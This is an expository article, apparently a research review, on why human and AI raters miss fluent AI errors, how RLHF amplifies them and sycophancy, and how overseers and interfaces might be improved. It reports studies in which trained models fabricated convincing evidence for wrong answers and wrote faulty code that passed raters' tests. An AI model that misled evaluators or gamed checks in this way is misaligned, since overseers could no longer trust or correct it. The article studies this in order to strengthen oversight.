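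Weighting raters by calibration has a similar weakness. Developers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers. If few of those questions are misleading, a rater can earn a high weight by being confidently right on ordinary questions, then be confidently wrong on misleading ones along with everyone else. Discussion before rating, another idea on AISI's list, could also fail on misleading questions if the most confident person sways the group, as Koriat expects.

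### How training selects for errors that pass

Shared mistakes do more damage in training, because they change the answers raters see next. Suppose raters approve 40% of plain wrong answers and 80% of fluent wrong ones. The developer keeps only the approved answers and trains the next version of the model to produce the same mix. If the model began with equal numbers of each, fluent wrong answers outnumber plain ones by 2 to 1 after one round, 4 to 1 after two and 8 to 1 after three.

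The next table adds correct answers to this invented example. Half of the answers are correct at the start, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones.

| | Before training | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| Fluent wrong answers | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| Plain wrong answers | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 60% | 67% | 76% |
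| Raters' discrimination (d') | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The model has improved and the raters are as careful as before, but their d' has fallen by about three quarters because the errors they could catch have almost disappeared. A rater's score on one model's answers may therefore be a poor predictor of their score on the next model's.

In practice, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then adjust the main model to score highly without moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what an idealised version of this process does. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It follows that for any kind of behaviour:

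new odds = old odds × (average e^(βr) of answers with the behaviour ÷ average e^(βr) of answers without it)

In the invented example, that ratio is 2 per round for fluent errors compared with plain ones. Because the formula averages exponentials, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the result. Strong training can therefore make a bad behaviour more common even if it earns less reward on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate answers favours the same kinds of answer, even without further training.

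### An experiment with human raters, and a dispute about it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people judged a model's answers before and after this kind of training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to check each answer against the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

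| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model based on earlier judges' verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

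The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. The untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the story task, raters also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, so weighting their verdicts by confidence would have given those mistakes extra influence.

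However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training set-up produced much of this effect. In the story task, the reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore gave it little incentive to answer correctly.

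Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three conditions with the full story available to both models, using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern still didn't return, so the missing text was not the whole explanation.

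Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply from Wen's team, who said the flawed supervision was deliberate. They said they wanted to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, because training will favour whatever sounds true if nobody checks whether answers are true. But real raters can check some answers, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect is in ordinary training.

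The corrected experiment also doesn't answer the main question, because it had no human raters. Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch, as happens in the invented example. To answer the question, people would need to judge the 28% of answers that the corrected model still got wrong.

### Agreement as a form of persuasion

The evidence is stronger for sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues describe a process that starts with this preference. A reward model trained on such data gives higher scores to agreement, and training with those scores then makes agreement more common, including agreement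 with mistakes.

In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief above correcting it, and that these gaps in score shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they examined. The shift should be small where a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes, because training then has little variation to select from. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

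Fluency is harder to penalise than sycophancy. A developer can test for sycophancy by changing the opinion in the user's question and seeing whether the answer changes with it. Fluency is desirable in right answers, so penalising it would make them worse too. Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to fluent errors as well as to agreement with the user, but their experiments measured only agreement.

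Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the 2024 experiment, but they accept that training on user feedback has given systems in public use an incentive to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on feedback from hired raters, whose job is to assess the answer and who have less reason to enjoy being told they are right.

### Do AI judges escape the problem?

A panel of AI judges seems to share even more of its mistakes than a panel of people does, although AI raters don't get tired and can read a whole story in seconds. Kohli tested nine models from seven families and found that together they were worth only about 2.2 independent judges on the main task. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Giving more weight to the more accurate models, or using other established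 methods of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

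Adding weaker models provided more independent evidence but didn't always make the verdict more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six alone. But its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the panel of three. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

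Plausible explanations also mislead AI judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, along with a question about it and a proposed answer. The models had to judge whether the answer matched the image. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied only whether it came with an explanation.

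Without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers. A plain justification lowered that to 29.7%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 28.6%. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, did no more harm than the plain justification. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so they had become more willing to accept answers in general (c fell by 0.39 to 0.45), with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d'). Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change.

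Longer explanations had a similar effect on people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The AI judges, however, did respond to an explanation's content. Empty filler made them slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. Text that supported the answer evidently swayed them, and it too often outweighed the image.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On easy questions, which judges could answer correctly 93% of the time, the explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. On the main set of questions, two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna did worse on a separate dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average. But telling them to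 be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's.

Training a model on these verdicts would favor wrong answers that come with explanations over those that don't. The judges accepted about 58% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70% with a plain one. If each round selected answers at those rates, an even mix of the two would have 1.8 explained wrong answers for every unexplained one after three rounds. With the invented raters, the ratio reached 8 to 1, a faster shift in the same direction.

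### Debate as a source of training labels

A critic could counter a plausible explanation by pointing out its flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

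Debate helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected right ones about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so they had little to contribute. The judges also did less checking of their own. One worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The study can't separate the effects of weak critics and passive judges, because it had only five pairings and the two occurred together.

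A ten-point reduction could matter a great deal in training because small differences in approval compound. In the invented example, raters approved 80% of right answers and 80% of fluent wrong ones, so training could not change the 2 to 1 ratio of right answers to fluent wrong ones. If a critic lowered approval of fluent wrong answers to 70%, ten rounds of training would raise that ratio to about 7.6 to 1. But the study measured only the accuracy of the labels, and nobody trained a model on them. A model trained this way would come to favour errors that the critic misses, so the critic's advantage might shrink with each round.

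## How should overseers be chosen?

If some people catch fluent errors that most others miss, an organisation could look for those people instead of trying to improve everyone. Irving and Askell made an early case for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They expected debate between AI systems to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate would make judges more reliable if they set a bias aside once a debater points it out, but less reliable if they enjoy hearing it confirmed. Debate might therefore work only when judges are above some threshold of ability, in which case slightly better judges could make a large difference. Irving and Askell described this as only an intuition. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall short.

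Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", modeled on the "superforecasters" of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed accurate for years, improved with practice and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit lasted at least a year.

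Unlike forecasters, overseers often never find out whether they were right. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people with more time to think. They also asked whether good judgment carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't, a judge's record on questions with known answers is weak evidence of how they will do on new ones. These problems remain open. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a recent call for a workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still list how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones among the field's urgent questions.

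If superjudges exist, developers might also copy their methods, but one attempt had little success. *Confirmation bias* gave GPT-3.5 the conversations of each of the 192 people who had questioned it, and told it to imitate that person's approach on 72 new questions. The model normally got 75% of these right. Its best score was 84.9%, but the best of 192 attempts will look good partly by luck. The paper also trained GPT-4o on research records from the two most accurate freelancers, but the model did no better than when it was simply asked the questions.

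### How developers have screened raters

OpenAI described how it screened labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by overall quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

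The ranking test most closely resembled oversight, but it scored candidates by how well they agreed with the researchers' opinions. A candidate could therefore lose marks for rejecting a fluent error that the researchers had missed.

Less is public about how developers have chosen raters since then. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, reports that Meta tested raters for Llama 2 on its guidelines, their reading and writing, and how they handled sensitive topics, but it found no such information in Meta's follow-up work.

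Developers commonly choose raters by how well they agree with experts or with other raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists these as the two usual criteria, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes developers choosing high-agreement raters to be "super raters". Agreement with experts is a good standard when the experts know the answer, but choosing raters who agree with each other can favor people who share the majority's mistakes.

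In the earlier example, a fifth of questions mislead most people, and eleven raters vote on each question. A candidate who answers every question correctly would agree with the majority 81% of the time. A candidate who is right on the ordinary questions but falls for every misleading one would agree 97.5% of the time, and would look like the better rater.

Some recent projects filter people this way. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long everyday situations last, researchers repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest competence score until the remaining workers agreed well enough. That is reasonable for common-sense questions, which most people get right, but riskier for fluent errors. Filtering may also fail to improve the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that leaving out workers who agreed less often with the researchers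 did not help, but taking the most common verdict of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

An AI system can also serve as the standard for judging people. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with labelled features, scored its human annotators against a language model and replaced the work of the two who disagreed with it most. A manual check confirmed that both had misunderstood the task. For example, they repeatedly labelled the word "Alarm" as a power socket. But this method would be circular for choosing people to oversee AI, because they would lose marks for catching the model's mistakes.

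### What would a test of traits gain?

A standard formula estimates how much a selection test improves performance:

expected gain = validity × selection intensity × spread between judges

Validity is the correlation between test scores and performance on the job. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations above average the chosen candidates score on the test. It is 0.80 for an employer who takes the top half of candidates and 1.40 for one who takes the top 20%. The spread is the standard deviation of performance between judges.

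*Confirmation bias* provides figures for a rough estimate of the gain from choosing overseers by numeracy. Numeracy correlated at 0.25 with accuracy among the people who questioned GPT-3.5, and the freelancers' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The top 20% on a numeracy test would average about 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing them would raise accuracy by 0.25 × 1.40 × 5, or about 1.8 points. An employer would have to test 50 people to hire ten, and each would give about one more correct verdict in every 57 than someone hired without the test. With that gain, the people who questioned GPT-3.5 would have scored about 73%, still below the 75% they could have got by accepting all of its original answers.

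Even this modest gain may be an overestimate, because much of the spread in scores could be luck. If all 48 questions were equally hard, the scores of equally able people would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from luck alone. If people got 92% right where GPT-4 was right and 20% where it was wrong, it would be about 4.5 points. The actual standard deviations in the two main groups were 4 and 6 points. If the freelancers hardly differed in ability, no test could have identified better ones.

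The gain could also be larger than 1.8 points, because the correlation and the spread used to calculate it come from different experiments. Luck weakens a correlation and widens a spread by the same factor, so the two errors would cancel out if both figures came from the same one. The correlation comes from people who answered only four questions each, and luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that spread, the gain would be 0.25 × 1.40 × 20, or 7 points. But the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.38, and numeracy did not predict accuracy in the fuller analyses, so the true gain could be close to zero or several points.

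Choosing good judges may also matter more if they work out their own answers than if they all start from the AI's. Among the ten freelancers who never saw GPT-4's answers, scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, about twice what luck would produce. That suggests a real spread of around 10 points, and that selecting people with the same test would gain about 3.5 points, but ten people are too few to be sure.

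Other traits also have problems as selection criteria. The version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in *Confirmation bias* didn't predict accuracy. Trust in AI was the strongest general predictor of following a wrong chatbot, but applicants can easily guess that they should claim to be sceptical. Even sincere sceptics might reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### Testing the work itself

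In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the job, as in a driving test. Would-be overseers could judge a set of AI answers, some with planted errors. This measures susceptibility directly, so the employer doesn't need to know which traits cause it.

Some research projects already use tests of this kind. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes an entry test that mirrored the fact-checking workers would later do. For *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, candidates had to score at least 85 out of 100 on theory, then label 50 practice items in close agreement with reference labels.

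Other projects select people by their knowledge or credentials. Raters for *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, had to answer seven of ten background questions correctly. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research, chose experts by their doctorates, publications and experience as reviewers. People chosen in these ways may be able to recognise an error, but neither method tests whether they will look for one. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* did a small version of their task before being hired, but the managers judged them on punctuality, commitment and cooperation, not on whether their answers were right.

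A test for overseers could contain 80 answers, 40 right and 40 wrong, to questions that experts have settled. Irving and Askell's requirements for debate experiments also apply here. The false answers must be plausible, and candidates shouldn't know the truth in advance but need some facts they can check. Nothing irrelevant should reveal which answers are false, so the AI system's own mistakes are better than errors an examiner has inserted into correct answers, which a change of style could reveal. The test should include mistakes that earlier raters approved, since training tends to leave them in place.

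The right answers help identify people who reject everything. Suppose a candidate accepts 34 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 40 wrong ones. With the standard correction for small counts, the acceptance rates are 84% and 45%, which give a discrimination (d') of 1.12 and an acceptance threshold (c) of −0.44. The employer should choose people mainly by d', because c is easier to change later, for example by adjusting the mix of cases on which people get feedback.

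A test with 20 answers, ten right and ten wrong, would be much too short. Even with 80, the candidate's true d' could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7, and with 20 the margin of error would be twice as wide. But 80 answers at five minutes each take almost seven hours, so an employer could start with a shorter test and drop only the candidates who do no better than guessing.

To compare the two approaches, suppose candidates have an average d' of 0.60, with a true standard deviation of 0.40, and the employer again takes the top 20%.

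| Selection method | Average d' of those chosen | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.60 | 82% | 63% |
| Trait test with a validity of 0.25 | 0.74 | 84% | 60% |
| Work sample with 80 answers | 1.04 | 87% | 54% |

The acceptance rates assume a c of −0.62, the value for the people who questioned GPT-3.5. Even the best group accepts more than half of the wrong answers, so choosing overseers carefully would not be enough to make oversight reliable.

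The example also assumes that the job is like the test. If skill on the test questions correlates only partly with skill on the job, the work sample's advantage shrinks in proportion. It still does better than the trait test as long as that correlation is above about 0.3. Employers can check this by testing the same people on two subjects, such as contract law and surgery, and comparing their scores.

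They should also retest the people they choose on new answers. Some candidates reach the top 20% through luck, so the group will do worse the second time even if nobody's ability has changed. In the invented example, the group's average would fall from 1.40 standard deviations above the mean to about 0.88. Tetlock's superforecasters showed no such decline, which is part of the evidence that their skill was real. A similar result would be good evidence that superjudges exist.

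A test in which half the answers are wrong can't show whether someone stays alert when errors are rare. AISI also lists staying alert in those conditions as a problem for auditors. To measure this, employers can plant errors in the real work. The project with the fact-checking test hid questions with known answers in every batch, at 5% to 10% of the total. An overseer who reviews 100 answers a day, including five planted errors, would see 100 planted errors in 20 working days, enough to estimate the share they miss to within about 10 percentage points. The employer has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them, and add new ones whenever the AI system changes.

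### Objections to selection

Candidates may have already seen the original CRT items, which are famous, and those who take the test at home can ask a chatbot. Work samples can leak too, so they need new items and supervision. The employer also has to make sure that the person who passes is the one who does the work. At least one freelancer in *Confirmation bias* delegated the task, which the researchers allowed.

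Selection can also exclude good judges unfairly. In the invented example, the trait test would exclude about 69% of the best fifth of candidates, and the work sample would exclude about 36%. Irving and Askell warn that any filter may bias the choice of judges. For example, a test with a tight time limit might exclude people who read English slowly but check claims well. English may also matter for the work, though. Among the 39 freelancers who could earn a bonus for accuracy, those with native-level English gave higher probabilities to the right answers, but there was no clear link in the whole sample. A work sample is easier to defend than a puzzle about bats and balls because it resembles the job. The employer should still compare pass rates between groups and allow as much time as the job does.

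A more basic objection is that questions about values may have no correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a drug interacts with alcohol, but perhaps not to whether a joke about a funeral is in bad taste. Without one, d' has no meaning, and a test of agreement with experts will favour people who share the experts' values. *D2VBench* asked for annotators with a master's degree and "no obvious value biases", but someone still had to judge whether annotators had such biases.

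OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT were also unrepresentative of the public. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

Developers could use selected judges for facts and a broad sample of people for values, but many questions involve both. For example, whether a town should lower its speed limit depends on how many injuries that would prevent and how much extra travel time people should accept to prevent one. Selected judges could check the estimate of injuries prevented before a wider group considers the trade-off.

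High scorers may also become overconfident, since passing a difficult test might make an overseer feel less need to check. In the law-school test experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people with more AI literacy were worse at judging their own performance. If candidates state how sure they are of each verdict, the selection test can also measure overconfidence. Someone who is 95% sure on average but right 75% of the time is a risk even with a good d'. Giving that person's verdicts less weight, as AISI suggests for poorly calibrated raters, would be less drastic than excluding them.

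### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act leaves the choice of test to employers. *Article 26* requires organisations using a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. It doesn't define competence or set a pass mark, and organisations remain free to arrange their own staff and resources.

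*Article 14*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to design the AI system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of AI training.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Shared mistakes would again limit the benefit. If two people each miss half of the false matches, 25% will get past both when their errors are independent, and 37.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

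Neither article applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards that would help companies comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

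The July amendment also weakened a separate duty to make sure staff know enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stronger requirement in Article 26, that overseers of high-risk systems be competent, still applies. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, and these could explain what counts as evidence of competence, such as a score on a work sample.

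## What should the interface do, and does it help those who need it most?

Choosing reviewers carefully still leaves many errors uncaught. In the invented example, even reviewers chosen by a work sample accepted 54% of wrong answers. Designers can try to lower that figure by changing what reviewers see and when they see it. A good design makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, but few tested designs clearly do that.

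### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function, such as a pilot's checklist, makes people stop and think before they can continue. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 people online which ingredient of a pictured meal to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

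When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who were shown its advice right away followed it, compared with 48% of those in the forcing conditions. Only 8% of people shown the advice right away picked the right ingredient, compared with 27% in the forcing conditions and 49% of people who had no AI.

Forcing may also have led people to reject more right advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same with immediate advice (56%) and forcing (57%), which implies that people accepted about 72% of right advice when they saw it immediately and 67% with forcing. Discrimination (d') therefore rose from about 0.22 to 0.49, and the acceptance threshold (c) from about −0.47 to −0.20. The five-point drop in accepting right advice could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65% with an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time.

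A later test of forcing is hard to interpret. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions-only group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and rejected the fewest sound ones, but neither result differed significantly from the control group's. The what-if-only group accepted the most faulty drafts, although participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

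When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for personal traits and repeated answers, the result flipped, and the assumption questions appeared to cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half (odds ratio 0.45). The adjusted model also reversed the order of all four groups and showed people doing better on faulty drafts, whereas the raw averages showed them doing worse. The researchers may have read the model's odds of a wrong verdict as the odds of a right one. In that case, the assumption questions roughly doubled the odds of a correct verdict. As it stands, the study is weak evidence either way.

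### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what should accompany an answer. They gave 308 Americans eight two-choice questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. (About 48% do.)

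| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d' means that people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, which is unsurprising with questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though still not much better than guessing. People also took about 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones when sources were added to a bare answer.

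Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When people opened a link, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but ignored them. They also accepted more right answers (82% versus 75%) and spent about twice as long on the question. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also unusually good, because they all led to real and relevant pages, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim.

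Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions. This is promising because readers wouldn't have to find the contradictions themselves. But the evidence comes from three questions, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting a harmless slip would make people reject a right answer.

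### Showing how sure the system is

A system could also tell people which answers to doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty reduced reliance less.

Their own experiment tested numerical displays. The 192 participants had degrees but did not work in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them, and they could also follow links or search the web. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument in a diagram, and others saw uncertain words shaded in red.

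| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

The differences in how well people told right answers from wrong ones could all be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall. The diagram of steps made them check less. They opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Perhaps they felt the diagram made checking unnecessary.

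A confidence display can't help much if the scores behind it are inaccurate, and language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept this flaw because real systems have it. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so a display with more accurate scores might help more.

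*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a confidence label can matter even when it carries no information. In the study, 5,151 Americans each read one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, a difference equivalent to a d' of only about 0.16.

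Many participants also saw a randomly assigned sign of high or low confidence. Ratings averaged 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 for those with a low one. The sign therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did, and it affected right and wrong answers alike. The experiment measured opinions of an answer, not whether people would act on it.

Users also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

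### Ten answers instead of one

Language models can give different answers to the same question, but a chatbot usually shows only one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university both a single GPT-4 answer and sets of ten. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, but with so few people they could have detected only a very large one. They did not compare how much people relied on right and wrong answers.

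The interviews suggest that people interpret differing answers in opposite ways. One participant said that disagreement between the answers would lower their trust, but also thought that it showed how much the model knew. Others took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Agreement among the answers can mislead readers. One question was which of three women has an elder brother. Keira, the oldest in her family, and Clarissa, the youngest in hers, each have a brother, while Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in the paper's example began by naming Keira. A reader who went with the majority would be wrong, though following the reasoning might help them notice that several answers contradicted themselves. Reading ten answers also takes longer. Swoopes and colleagues allowed up to four minutes for ten answers and up to two for one.

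A more deliberate version shows an argument for each side. In *Confirmation bias*, this made people more reluctant to accept the model's answer.

### Warnings about error

Many chatbots carry a short notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a notice with a fuller warning in an experiment on health questions with 500 Americans. The fuller warning was a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some participants also read about how language models work.

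Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the short notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. People did not become more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Many said they would be more cautious and check important information, but few said how.

With only the short notice, people who knew least about AI trusted it most. The cards narrowed this gap by lowering their trust more than other people's. The reported estimates imply that trust fell by roughly 0.6 points for someone one standard deviation below average in AI literacy and 0.2 points for someone one standard deviation above. The cards also lowered confidence in deciding when to rely on AI by about 0.3 points among people one standard deviation below average in need for cognition, but raised it slightly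 among those above average.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted right or wrong answers. Lower trust could lead people to reject both. Lower confidence could also be an improvement if those people had been too sure of themselves.

### Do these measures mainly help people who already make an effort?

A link helps only people who open it, and a pause to think may not help someone who just waits for it to end. So the people who need help most may gain least. Buçinca and colleagues call this an intervention-generated inequality, and looked for it by splitting their participants in half by need for cognition.

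| Need for cognition | Followed wrong advice: immediate | Followed wrong advice: forcing | Picked right ingredient despite wrong advice: immediate | Picked right ingredient despite wrong advice: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 57% | 8% | 29% |
| Low | 50% | 37% | 9% | 26% |

The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helped people high in need for cognition, and Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* repeats that conclusion. The drop in following wrong advice was statistically significant only in the high group, but a significant result in one group and not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The share who followed wrong advice fell by about a quarter of its original level in both groups. The share who picked the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group, a four-point gap with a margin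 of error of about 16 points.

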